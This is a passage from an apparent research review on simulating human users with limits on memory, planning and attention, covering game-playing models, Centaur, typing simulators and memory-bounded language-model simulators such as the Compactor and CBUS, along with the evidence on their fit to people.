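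The model has ten adjustable numbers. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated them separately for 40 people, from about 137 moves each, and predicted 40.8 percent of the moves they had held back. They also compared the model with 22 alternatives, some made by removing a part of it. Scoring by features, looking ahead and overlooking things were all essential for predicting people's choices.

Overlooking mattered most when a person missed a chance to complete four in a row or failed to block an opponent about to do so. An eye-tracking experiment gave separate evidence of overlooking. Van Opheusden and colleagues picked out positions where a model that never overlooks anything gave the person's move a low probability. In most of these, the person had spent no time looking at the square the model preferred. The eye movements played no part in choosing the limit, so they provide the kind of independent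 check that critics of resource rationality ask for.

The model also passed a version of the Turing test. Thirty people who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and judged whether people or computers had played them. They were right 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did a little better with longer sequences, so simulated users may also be easier to detect in long conversations.

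This planning model and a depth-limited engine both search a limited number of moves ahead, but they fail in opposite ways. An engine that searches one move deep checks every legal move, so it always finds an immediate win but cannot detect a trap two moves away. The planning model fits people best when it searches four to six moves ahead along a few lines, planning the later moves only loosely, and it can miss an immediate win. Similarly, a simulated customer with a simple depth limit would catch every mistake in an agent's latest message but never consider next month's bill, whereas a real customer might worry about the bill and fail to notice that the agent has just booked the wrong date.

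Players gained about 90 rating points over five sessions of practice. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of these to overlooking less and 36 to planning more deeply. But when people had 20 seconds for each move instead of 5, they planned further ahead but also overlooked more, and they played no better. A simulated user that becomes more careful when it has more time would not reproduce this result.

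*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) compared the planning model with trained networks, using 10.9 million games from a mobile app. The best network predicted 41.7 percent of moves and the planning model 34.9 percent. Both used a single set of parameters for all 1.2 million players, so the comparison left out one of the planning model's advantages, that it can be fitted to each person from few moves. The network's score was probably close to the best possible, since making the network larger no longer helped much.

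Kuperwajs and colleagues looked for what the planning model was missing in the positions where it disagreed most with the network. This filters out many human moves that no model could predict. The planning model missed people's preference for opening in a corner, especially the upper left one, which has no strategic purpose and doesn't follow from any limit in the model. It also failed to block some immediate threats that people did block, because attractive attacking moves elsewhere made it discard the defensive move too early. Giving more weight to threats fixed this, but closed only about a tenth of the gap to the network in log-likelihood, a measure of how much probability a model gives to the moves people made.

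People therefore have habits as well as limits, and a network can learn both from enough data. The planning model had already been tested extensively before the network revealed its faults. A new model of a forgetful customer, built from a few plausible numbers, is likely to have more faults.

### Typing

Models built from limits work well for touchscreen typing, where researchers can measure the body's constraints and most people have had a lot of practice. *CRTypist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a typist whose eyes can guide the finger to the next key or check the text for mistakes, but can't do both at once. A working memory keeps track of what the typist has typed, and its two main components are correctness and certainty (*CRTypist*, supplementary material). The simulated typist learns to divide its attention as well as these limits allow, and Shi and colleagues report that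 its movements and performance match human data.

The original model dealt mainly with finger slips. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) adds errors caused by forgetting and by not knowing the correct spelling. Li and Feit (2026), in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, extend this work to the suggestions shown above a phone's keyboard. Their simulated typist has to decide when the suggestions are worth looking at. They report that it reproduces human typing with and without suggestions, and they use it to predict how people would adapt to different designs.

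The best argument for models built from limits is that they can test keyboards that don't exist yet. A network trained on typing records would have no data on a new keyboard, but a model of eyes, fingers and memory can simulate typing on it. However, the evidence is that these models match human typing, which doesn't settle whether a network trained on the same records would predict it better.

Conversation suits models built from limits less well than typing does. A typist's aim is clear, and the finger's speed and accuracy can be measured. Someone talking to a chatbot may want reassurance, information or company, and a modeller who gets the aim wrong may mistake a preference for a limit.

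### Choosing between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, combined theory with machine learning. They collected people's choices in about 10,000 problems, such as whether to take $20 for certain or a 30 percent chance of $80. As *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* explains, they first classified the possible theories by how the parts of a problem might affect each other. They then used each theory to constrain what a neural network could learn, and compared how well the networks predicted people's choices.

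For example, one constrained network might have to value each gamble separately, while another could let a gamble's value depend on the alternative. If loosening a constraint greatly improves the predictions, the theory behind that constraint has left something out. Peterson and colleagues found that people seemed to weigh the same amounts and probabilities differently depending on the problem, and that a fairly simple theory that allowed for this predicted their choices better than the classic theories did.

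These theories concern how people value money and chance, and don't set explicit limits on memory or attention, but the same method could help model both. For example, a modeller could compare a simulated user with limited memory to a flexible network trained on the same conversations, to see how much of people's behaviour forgetting doesn't explain. This needs a lot of data. Kuperwajs and colleagues warn that with less data, a flexible network may fit chance patterns in the sample.

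### Centaur

Centaur takes learning from human data much further. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) collected 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They wrote the experiments out as text, including what each person saw and did, and trained a large language model to predict the choices. The tasks included gambling, learning by trial and error, and memory.

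Centaur predicted the behavior of people it hadn't trained on better than existing cognitive models did in almost every experiment. It also generalized to new cover stories, changed tasks, and even some kinds of task missing from its training. A conventional cognitive model usually applies to one kind of task, so this breadth is Centaur's main attraction for simulating users.

Centaur's main results come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real choices up to that point. A simulated user has to build on its own earlier messages instead, so if it becomes slightly too consistent or too well informed in the third turn, the error can carry into the fourth. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur generate its own behaviour in a few tasks, and in one that involved exploring unfamiliar options, its scores were similar to people's. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in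 *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from human data. They accept that Centaur predicts well but conclude that it isn't yet a reliable substitute for participants.

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, tested Centaur for limits that any model of the human mind should have. Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. It may predict many human choices correctly and still, as a simulated user in a long conversation, remember a warning that almost everyone would have forgotten.

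*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to calling Centaur a model of cognition, since it specifies no mental mechanisms. It argues that Centaur could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to people. This is acceptable for someone who only wants to predict the next choice in a familiar experiment, but usually not for someone testing an AI system, because new systems put people in situations that no experiment has recorded. In those situations, it helps to know whether a prediction depends on forgetting, habit or the wording of the task.

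### Playing below its knowledge

A model can match a weak player's moves without reproducing the gaps in that player's knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined Maia-2, a single network that imitates players of any rating it is given. They chose positions where it blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate on average, and the rating setting made almost no difference to their accuracy.

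Next, they retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a move. With Maia-2 set to a rating below 1200, its accuracy in finding the best move rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. The earlier layers already contained the information needed to find the better move, but the original final layer used it differently.

People, too, sometimes fail to use what they know, as when a chess beginner who knows what a fork is still walks into one. But a beginner who has never heard of forks can't suddenly start avoiding them, whereas a small change can make Maia-2 play much better. The same could happen with a language model playing an inexperienced user. A hint that wouldn't help a real beginner might lead the model to use everything it knows, and a tester would then overrate the assistant that gave the hint. Jiao and colleagues studied only chess, and present language models as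 a case still to test.

### Do language models skip human limits?

Most simulated users run on language models that, unlike Centaur, have had no special training on data from human experiments. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested several such models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on the gambles that Peterson and colleagues had collected. The models' answers favored the gamble with the higher average payoff more often than people's real choices do, both when the models predicted someone else's choice and when they played the person choosing. People also overestimate how rationally others choose. When the models inferred a person's preferences from a choice, their inferences closely matched those that people make.

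Those models are now old, and greater ability may not remove the problem. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews comparisons of people and language models in economic games. In one from 2024, language models that reasoned better came closer to the theoretical solution of a bargaining game and further from what people do. In a 2025 study of the "beauty contest", where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, language models also played closer to theory than people had. (If the fraction is two thirds, theory recommends zero. People usually guess much higher.)

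Teo offers an explanation in terms of limits. People can't work out the full solution to a game, so their choice differs from it by an amount δ:

human choice = theoretical solution + δ

Language models are trained on textbooks that contain the solutions to well-known games. According to Teo, a model retrieves the answer without doing the limited thinking that produces δ in people, so its own δ for these games should be close to zero. When told to act less rationally, it retrieves examples of irrational behaviour instead. In unfamiliar games, Teo expects language models to make different errors from people.

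Some of the results in Teo's own review don't fit this account. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the standard solution is never to cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent, so the model was further from the standard solution. It was also more generous than people in the dictator game, where the standard solution is to give nothing. In another study, GPT-4 bid too much for an item whose true value nobody knew, even though economics textbooks explain this mistake, the "winner's curse", at length.

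Teo describes language models as generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to theory than people. These tendencies are distinct, and in some games they lead to opposite choices. Training models to be helpful, polite assistants could explain their generosity without any appeal to retrieval.

A language model may also retrieve human behaviour rather than solutions. In Monroe and colleagues' chess comparison, GPT-3.5 predicted 53.7 percent of human moves, more than Maia-2, although it wasn't built for chess. The internet contains huge numbers of games between ordinary players, mistakes included, so a model that continues such a game may play as a person would. If this is right, what a language model retrieves depends on whether its training data contains more human behaviour or more worked solutions for that kind of situation. Worked solutions are unusually plentiful for economic games, but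 not for situations such as asking a chatbot for a refund.

Teo presents no new data but proposes four tests of whether a model's δ resembles a person's:

- It should vary with features of the situation, such as the stakes or whether the opponent has a name.
- It should lean in the direction that a known human bias predicts.
- In repeated games, each choice should depend on the person's previous choice, even after allowing for the state of the game.
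- It should stay about the same when the researcher rewords the game.

A language model could pass some of these tests by imitation alone, because its training data describes both human biases and solutions. Passing would show that its choices look human, but not how it made them.

Unfamiliar games are better for finding a language model's own limits. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), 27 language models played 1,404 games of four-in-a-row on the same 4-by-9 board that van Opheusden and colleagues used. Another language model then reconstructed the moves they had considered from their written reasoning. The study describes their planning as short-sighted. People's moves in this game fit a model that plans several moves ahead but sometimes overlooks what is on the board, so a short-sighted language model could lose as often as a person does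 but for a different reason.

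## Can a person's limits be measured in one task and reused in another?

Van Opheusden and colleagues used people's moves in four-in-a-row to estimate how much the players overlook, then used the estimates to predict more moves in the same game. Developers of simulated users usually have to borrow their numbers from other tasks. For example, a developer may take a memory span of 4 from laboratory tests with digits or words and apply it to a simulated customer who is trying to repair a phone. This makes sense only if the number describes the person and not just the test. Researchers would have to be able to estimate it from behaviour, get about the same result when they retest the person, and find that it still holds in a different task.

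### Working out a limit from behaviour

Nobody knows a real person's true retention probability, so researchers can't check an estimate against it. They therefore test their methods on simulated people first. They choose the parameter values, simulate behaviour with the model, estimate the parameters from that behaviour alone, and compare the estimates with the values they chose. Psychologists call this check parameter recovery. Estimates from real people mean little if the method fails this check, but passing it only shows that the method works for people who behave as the model assumes, and real people may not.

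Zhu and colleagues ran this check on the forgetful agents in their maze. An observer can see what the agent sees and where it goes, but not what it remembers, and has to estimate θ, the chance that the agent loses each stored sighting of the object at each step. An exact calculation would have to consider every way the agent's memory could have changed, and there are soon too many to handle.

For each candidate value of θ, their solution, a nested particle filter, instead keeps a sample of guesses about what the agent remembers. After each step, it adds the newest observation to every guess and randomly deletes stored sightings at rate θ. It then calculates how likely the agent's actual move would be under each guess, and gives more weight to the guesses and candidate values that made the move likely.

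Suppose the agent turns back to look at the object again. If it forgets a lot, it might do this 40 percent of the time. If it never forgets, it has no reason to turn back and might do so only 2 percent of the time, through noise. Seeing the agent turn back therefore multiplies the odds of heavy forgetting, relative to perfect memory, by 20.

After 100 steps, the method's estimate of θ was off by less than 0.01 on average, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. Some values were hard to tell apart at first. When the true θ was 0.4, the program took a while to rule out 0.6, because both values can lead to similar moves. Very noisy agents also took longer to identify.

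But these users were all simulated, and the same model was used to produce their behaviour and to interpret it. The program was given the layout of the maze, the way the agents forgot and how noisily they chose, and the true θ was always one of the 11 values it tested. With a real person, an observer would have to guess all of this. If the person tended to forget the oldest items instead of losing items at random, for example, the program would still produce an estimate of θ, and the observer couldn't detect the mistake from the estimate alone.

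### When two explanations fit equally well

Assuming that the noise level is known avoids a common difficulty, which is that different combinations of forgetting and noise can produce the same behavior. In the example of the forgotten warning about login codes, a user with a retention probability of 0.80 and an inverse temperature of 1 rejects the bad advice 47 percent of the time. A user who forgets slightly faster (retention probability 0.76) and chooses more noisily (inverse temperature 0.5) rejects it equally often.

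| Turns since the warning | Retention 0.80, inverse temperature 1 | Retention 0.76, inverse temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 76% | 65% |
| 5 | 47% | 47% |
| 20 | 28% | 38% |

Testing at other delays can again distinguish the two users, but only with enough data. After one turn, their rejection rates are 11 percentage points apart. A rate based on ten decisions is typically off by about 14 points, and one based on 100 decisions by four or five. It is hard to get 100 such decisions from one person, because they would soon learn what the test was about. Researchers can combine many people's answers, but this measures the group rather than any one person.

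Testing more delays doesn't resolve every trade-off between parameters. Softmax multiplies the inverse temperature by the difference in value between the options, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. At every delay, a precise user who cares little about the warning behaves exactly like a noisy user who cares a lot. The researcher has to determine either the precision or the value in some other way, for instance by paying people known amounts for good decisions.

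Some parameters of a model can also be recovered more accurately than others. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which people learn by trial and error which of two pictures pays more. Their model included an inverse temperature and two learning rates, one setting how far a person's expectations move after a gain and the other after a loss. In 100 simulated people, the better estimation methods recovered the inverse temperature and the learning rate for losses well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between true and estimated values. The correlation for the gain learning rate was only about 0.6.

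A larger model in the same study added a parameter for how much people learn about the picture they didn't choose. By one method, this model best explained real people's choices, but the same method recovered the extra parameter no better than chance. A model can therefore fit people's choices well even if some of its parameters aren't measured reliably enough to reuse in another task.

### Testing the same person twice

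Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven well-known tests of attention and self-control twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue letters. The mismatch slows almost everyone down, and the extra time is the person's score.

Hedge and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

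reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

A reliability of 1 means that everyone gets the same score both times, and 0 means that the test cannot distinguish one person from another. The Stroop score had a reliability of 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. In the flanker task, where people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by arrows pointing the other way, the reliabilities were 0.40 and 0.57. In the Navon task, people identify a large letter or the small letters it is made of. One score, for how much faster they recognise the large letter, had a reliability of 0, although the group as a whole showed a strong effect in each session.

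This can happen because, under the formula, reliability is low if the measurement is poor or if people are very alike. In the first group, the flanker score had a smaller measurement error than ordinary reaction times (15 milliseconds against 24) but was much less reliable (0.40 against 0.74), because people differ more in overall speed than in how much the surrounding arrows slow them down. Experimenters prefer tasks that affect everyone in about the same way, which is why many famous tasks are poor measures of how people differ.

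When people score alike on a test, the group's average describes most of them fairly well, so the test can still help a developer who only wants to simulate an average customer. But it would be a poor basis for giving one simulated customer a better attention span than another.

Redesigning tests can make individual scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of these tasks that force people to process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a combination of two other tasks produced reliable individual scores in under 100 trials each.

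Parameters estimated with a model can be unreliable. Schaaf and colleagues tested 69 people on the picture task twice, five weeks apart, and the reliability of their learning rates never exceeded 0.27. For simulated people whose learning rates stayed the same, the better estimation methods gave reliabilities between 0.55 and 0.86, so estimation error alone can't explain the result. Either people learned differently the second time, or the model doesn't describe how they learn. Inverse temperature was more reliable, at about 0.4 to 0.5.

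The estimation method can also make a large difference to reliability. In a second task, where the better option changed from time to time, the reliability of inverse temperature was about 0.01 with the standard method and 0.61 with a method that uses the whole group's data to moderate extreme individual estimates. Both methods used the same choices from the same people.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023) used a different task and found good reliability for learning rates in 50 people tested two weeks apart. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) retested 115 people on five tasks after two weeks. The average reliability was 0.43 when the parameters were estimated separately for each session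 and 0.64 when both sessions were estimated together. On one task, though, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero.

Practice can also change a parameter for everyone. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people's sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first session and one three days later, then levelled off. A value measured in a single session may therefore describe only newcomers, and a simulated user who is meant to have talked to the same chatbot every day for months may need a different one.

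### From one task to another

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the first, people learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the second, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box switched without notice. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each of up to five pictures, from feedback that was always accurate.

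The same people had very different parameters in different tasks. Their average learning rate after good results was 0.07 in the button task, 0.22 in the butterfly task and 0.77 in the box task. These values varied more from task to task than from person to person. Average forgetting was 0.06 in the butterfly task and 0.19 in the button task, and a person's forgetting in one did not predict their forgetting in the other.

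Decision noise carried over better between tasks. People who chose more noisily with the butterflies also tended to do so in each of the other tasks, although noise with the boxes didn't predict noise in the button task.

Eckstein and colleagues also simulated people who had the same parameters in all three tasks. In these simulations, every parameter in one task predicted its counterpart in another, so their method would have detected full transfer if real people had shown it.

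The difference in forgetting would be large enough to change a test's result. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer uses each forgetting rate as the chance that a simulated user forgets the login-code warning on any given turn. With an inverse temperature of 1, the user rejects the bad advice after five turns 73 percent of the time with the butterfly rate and 48 percent with the button rate. Both rates come from the same people on the same day, and neither is obviously the right one for a conversation.

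People may still have stable limits. Learning rates were highest where the correct answer kept switching, and forgetting was highest where there was most to remember, so these rates may partly reflect how people adapted to each task. Resource rationality predicts such adaptation. If it is right, a developer should carry over the underlying limit and let the simulated user adapt to the new task, as Zhu and colleagues did by training their agents separately for each level of forgetting. But this requires separating the limit from the adaptation, and fitting a learning or forgetting rate to one task doesn't do that.

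Pike and colleagues found a similar pattern in 548 people. Among parameters meant to measure the same thing in different tasks, only those resembling inverse temperature were correlated. The strongest correlation was 0.23, or about 0.35 after correcting for measurement error, so one parameter accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the other. Learning rates showed no such correlation, but only two tasks had them, and one of those measured its parameters badly.

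Scores on working-memory tests have a better record of tracking performance outside the test. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* cites studies that link working-memory capacity to reading comprehension, mathematical ability, academic achievement and multitasking.

However, these links concern how people rank against each other, and a simulator needs an actual number. An above-average memory span is a reason to expect a customer to follow long instructions better than most people, but it doesn't show whether they will remember four of the agent's nine steps or seven. Even simple memory tests give different numbers. People in one recent study could repeat about seven digits in order but only six in reverse.

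The usual memory limit of four is measured in "chunks", groups of items that a person remembers as a unit. Someone who knows phones might remember "reset the network settings" as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember each menu and button separately. With a memory span of four, one customer could therefore remember a whole repair and another only a single step, so the developer would also have to model what each customer knows.

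### Can a language model make the transfer?

Instead of using these numbers, a developer could try showing a language model how real people forget and letting it infer the rest. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with GPT-5.4 on two of the ten memory tasks in its benchmark. In the digit-span task, people repeat longer and longer series of digits. In the word-recognition task, they see one word at a time and say whether it has appeared before, until they have made three mistakes.

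Wang and colleagues put the complete answers of five randomly chosen people, mistakes included, into the model's instructions. The answers came either from the task the model was about to do or from the other task, and when they came from the other task, the researchers told the model so in the instructions. They compared the model's scores with those of the human participants.

Examples from the same task made the model's scores more humanlike than any instruction without examples did, including a reminder that people have limited memory. Examples from the other task hardly helped, whether they showed people forgetting digits and the model was tested on words, or the reverse.

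The likely reason is that records from the same task indicate roughly what score the model should produce. If five people fail at around seven digits, the model can copy that limit without modeling its cause. To use the same records for word recognition, it would have to infer something about human memory and apply it to a different task. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the structure of the particular task, not from seeing human mistakes in general.

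This result comes from one model on two tasks, and it is evidence about GPT-5.4 rather than human memory. A person's limits might carry over well between tasks even if the model can't tell how. Developers would still face the same practical difficulty. A phone company with recordings of customers losing track of instructions could use them as examples, but there may be no such recordings for a new product or a rare crisis, where developers most need a simulated user.

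## How is a memory limit imposed on a language model, and does it bring scores to human levels?

A developer who has no records of forgetful customers to copy can still make a simulated user forget by deleting the text it has read. Two teams have built simulators that do this. In both, a language model reads a text, writes a few notes and then answers questions from the notes alone. This usually brings its scores closer to people's, but how close depends heavily on the model, because some fit far more into four notes than others.

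### Why a reminder isn't enough

Before building a mechanism to limit the model's memory, Wang and colleagues tried giving it instructions. One prompt told the model to behave like a realistic human and to remember "that humans have limited memory and therefore sometimes make mistakes."

A prompt like this leaves the whole text in the model's context window, the text it can draw on while writing, so the model still has access to every word. In the digit-span task, the digits disappear for the imaginary participant described in the prompt but remain in the model's context. To seem forgetful, the model has to predict what a person would have forgotten and leave that out, even though it could answer in full.

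Most models match human memory limits poorly, even when the prompt mentions people. Wang and colleagues tested nine models, and all of them could repeat 20 digits when the prompt didn't mention people. People averaged 6.88 digits. When the prompt did mention people, five models still repeated 20 digits and a sixth managed 19.4. Two fell to about 13, and the last fell to 4.3, well below the human average.

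A more precise instruction isn't reliable either. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told two models to play a below-average pupil who gets about two in three questions right on a reading test. Llama 3.3 70B still answered almost everything correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite complied, and its average score came within about 7 percentage points of real pupils'. But this instruction contains the score the simulator is supposed to predict, so it wouldn't help with a test that pupils haven't taken yet.

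### Four labelled notes

Wang and colleagues' mechanism, the Compactor, gives the model a store that holds four notes. Each note has a short label, such as "characters", and a text that the model writes. The model has one tool that writes a note, replacing any note with the same label, and another that deletes a note. When the store is full, the program rejects notes with new labels, so the model has to delete or overwrite something first.

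In the first phase, the model receives everything a person would see and writes notes until it has finished. The program then calls the model again with only the four notes and the question, so no prompt can recover the original text.

The program limits the number of notes but not their length. Wang and colleagues limit length only through the prompt, where they ask for one chunk per note and describe a chunk as "a small bundle of information a person would bind together". When the task is to repeat a sequence, a chunk should have one to three items. This part of the limit therefore still depends on a persona prompt, which models can fail to follow. Four notes of three digits each would hold 12 digits. With the Compactor, GPT-5.4 repeated 19 digits and Claude Opus 4.6 repeated 20, so both must have put at least five digits into one of their notes.

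### A short list of facts

Balog and Bakken's Cognitively Bounded User Simulator (CBUS) simulates a Norwegian fifth-grade pupil, aged 10 or 11, taking a reading test. In the first stage, the model reads the text and lists at most C facts from it in its own words. The program then removes the text, and in the second stage the model answers the questions from the list. Unlike the Compactor, CBUS has no labels and no tools for revising the list.

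The memory limit comes in two versions. In the single-pass version, the model lists four facts before it sees any question and uses the same list throughout the test. In the question-guided version, which Balog and Bakken call "targeted scanning", the model sees each question along with the text and makes a new list of at most two facts that seem relevant.

One of the test's questions is which colour of underwear to wear in Brazil on New Year's Eve when wishing for love, and the options are yellow, red and green. A single-pass pupil has the answer only if it is among the four facts on its list, and otherwise has to choose some other way. A question-guided pupil only has to find the right sentence in the text, which is easy for a language model. The question-guided version restricts how much the pupil takes from the text at a time, but it hardly restricts memory, since the pupil is given the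 text again for every question.

Balog and Bakken chose both values of C in advance instead of fitting them to pupils' answers. Two is the smallest value that lets a pupil combine facts from different parts of a text, and four comes from research on adults.

### Four of what?

Both simulators take the number four from *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001). Cowan reviewed many kinds of experiment and put the limit at three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Cowan considered George Miller's more famous figure from 1956, "seven, plus or minus two", more of a rough estimate and a rhetorical device than a real limit.

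As in the phone repair example, the number of chunks depends on what a person already knows. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) mentions the letters AWOLNASAMIA, which are three chunks to someone who recognises AWOL, NASA and MIA but may be eleven to someone else. Cowan's estimate therefore applies only when researchers can identify the chunks, for instance by stopping people from grouping the items. Otherwise they may be measuring both capacity and grouping, which is probably why people can repeat about seven digits rather than four.

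Nobody controls how a language model groups information in its notes. *Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001), a commentary on Cowan's article, treats a chunk as a group of concepts that are closely linked among themselves but only loosely linked to those in other groups. A summary of a whole story could arguably qualify as one chunk. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011) point out in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* that chunks can also contain other chunks, as paragraphs contain phrases and phrases contain words. A limit of four notes therefore does not limit how much information the notes hold.

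Larger chunks can be harder for people to recall. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which recall got worse as the number of items grew, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. The model that best fitted the results allowed some chunks to break into their parts, whereas a note in the Compactor stays intact however long it is.

People's apparent memory limit also depends on how researchers measure it. In one experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people scored strictly for order did about equally well with eight single words and four learned pairs, which suggests a limit on the number of words. With more lenient scoring, they did about equally well with six single words and six pairs, which suggests a limit on the number of chunks. When researchers prevented silent rehearsal of the words, people recalled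 about three chunks, regardless of chunk size.

Some researchers still think the number is closer to seven. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) describe an argument that Cowan counted the things people hold in mind but not the attention they need for the procedure they are carrying out. Their own experiments offer some support for this, since estimates from two visual tasks differed by about one unit, which they attribute to the procedure. If they are right, a customer working out how to open a menu has less room for the agent's instructions. The Compactor has four places for notes regardless of what else the simulated customer has to do.

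Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that capacity limits memory for the links between items, not for the items themselves. As his word lists got longer, people more often confused the listed words with each other, but very rarely with words that weren't on the list. A customer might similarly remember both Tuesday and Friday but forget which is the delivery date and which is the refund deadline. A written note that reads "refund deadline: Friday" preserves the link along with the words.

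Both simulators also leave out the effect of time on memory. Cowan considers it possible that only the focus of attention is limited in how many items it can hold, while other temporary stores lose their contents over time. Notes in the Compactor and CBUS don't fade, so a simulated user would remember a noted fact as well after fifty turns as after one.

Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026), in *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, tightened the Compactor by limiting each note to one sentence of at most 15 words and telling the model that a chunk is a single fact. Four notes then hold at most 60 words, about half the length of their shortest passages. This is a real limit for prose, but it would do little in a digit-span task, because the four notes could hold 60 digits if each digit counts as a word.

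### Ten memory tasks

Wang and colleagues compared their nine models with 50 people on ten tasks. The tasks included repeating digits, recognising words, keeping track of which city each of several people lived in, answering questions about a Wikipedia passage, retelling a story and finding routes on a map from memory.

Their measure of similarity compares all the scores on a task, not just the averages. After rescaling the scores by the range of possible scores on each task, it is:

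similarity = 1 − ∫ |F_people(t) − F_model(t)| dt

F(t) is the share of scores at or below t. The integral is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's scores would have to move to match people's. For example, suppose three people score 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, while a model scores 7 in each of three runs. The averages are the same, but two of the model's scores have to move by 2 points, an average of 1.33 across the three. On a scale from 0 to 1 this is 0.133, so the similarity is about 0.87.

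The digit-span results show how differently the models used their notes. (Qwen3 8B appears twice because it can answer directly or "think", writing out its reasoning first.)

| Digits repeated (people: 6.88) | No mention of people | Reminder of limited memory | Compactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 20 | 4.3 | 9 |
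| Qwen3 Next 80B | 20 | 19.4 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 13.3 | 8 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 20 | 12.6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With the memory limit, five models scored within about two digits of people. Llama 3 8B couldn't repeat a single digit, yet its similarity to people rose from 0.32 to 0.68, because its new score of 0 is closer to the human score of 6.88 than its original score of 20 was. A simulated user that can't recall any digits can therefore count as a large improvement on this measure.

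All the Compactor averages in this task are whole numbers, which suggests that each model got nearly the same score every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the Compactor to reproduce the differences between people.

The Compactor raised average similarity across the ten tasks from 0.60 to 0.87 for Qwen3 8B with thinking and from 0.61 to 0.82 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.63 to 0.74, and Claude Opus 4.6 only from 0.60 to 0.67. The memory reminder helped all four much less, adding at most 0.07. These figures look high partly because some tasks are easy for people. In a task that involved memorising recipes for making objects, people averaged 12.6 out of 15, so a model with a perfect score already had a similarity of 0.81.

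The Compactor helped most with tasks that require remembering a sequence, such as digit span and word recognition. But even in word recognition, where Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30.7 correct answers and people averaged 34.5, the similarity was only 0.57. Since the averages were close, the model's individual scores must have been spread very differently from people's.

The memory limit helped less when a few notes could hold everything needed to answer the questions. After reading a passage of about 600 words, people answered 7.1 out of 10 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote four notes and answered all ten correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 9.5. Llama 3.3 70B scored below people, at 4.9.

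For two models, the notes even worked as a memory aid. In the task about who lives where, people could track 6.8 homes. With the Compactor, Qwen3 30B Thinking rose from 4.6 homes to 10, and Qwen3 Next 80B rose from 6.6 to 10. Writing things down helps people too, and the Compactor doesn't distinguish between remembering something and having a written record of it.

Wang and colleagues also compared the Compactor's four notes with a short, ordinary summary. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 8B with thinking, the Compactor brought scores closer to people's than the summary did. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this result. The summary prompt instructed the model to make sure it captured what it would need, while the Compactor's prompt instructed it to "accept that the rest will be lost". A fairer comparison would use the same wording for both.

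### Choosing the easier text

A simulator whose scores are too high can still be useful if it ranks texts in the right order. A tutoring system, for instance, only needs to predict which of two explanations a student will remember better. Wang and colleagues tested this with ten invented biographies, each in four versions: one in simple language, one in harder language, one that stated the important facts twice, and one with irrelevant details added. One hundred people each read one text for three minutes and then answered ten questions from memory.

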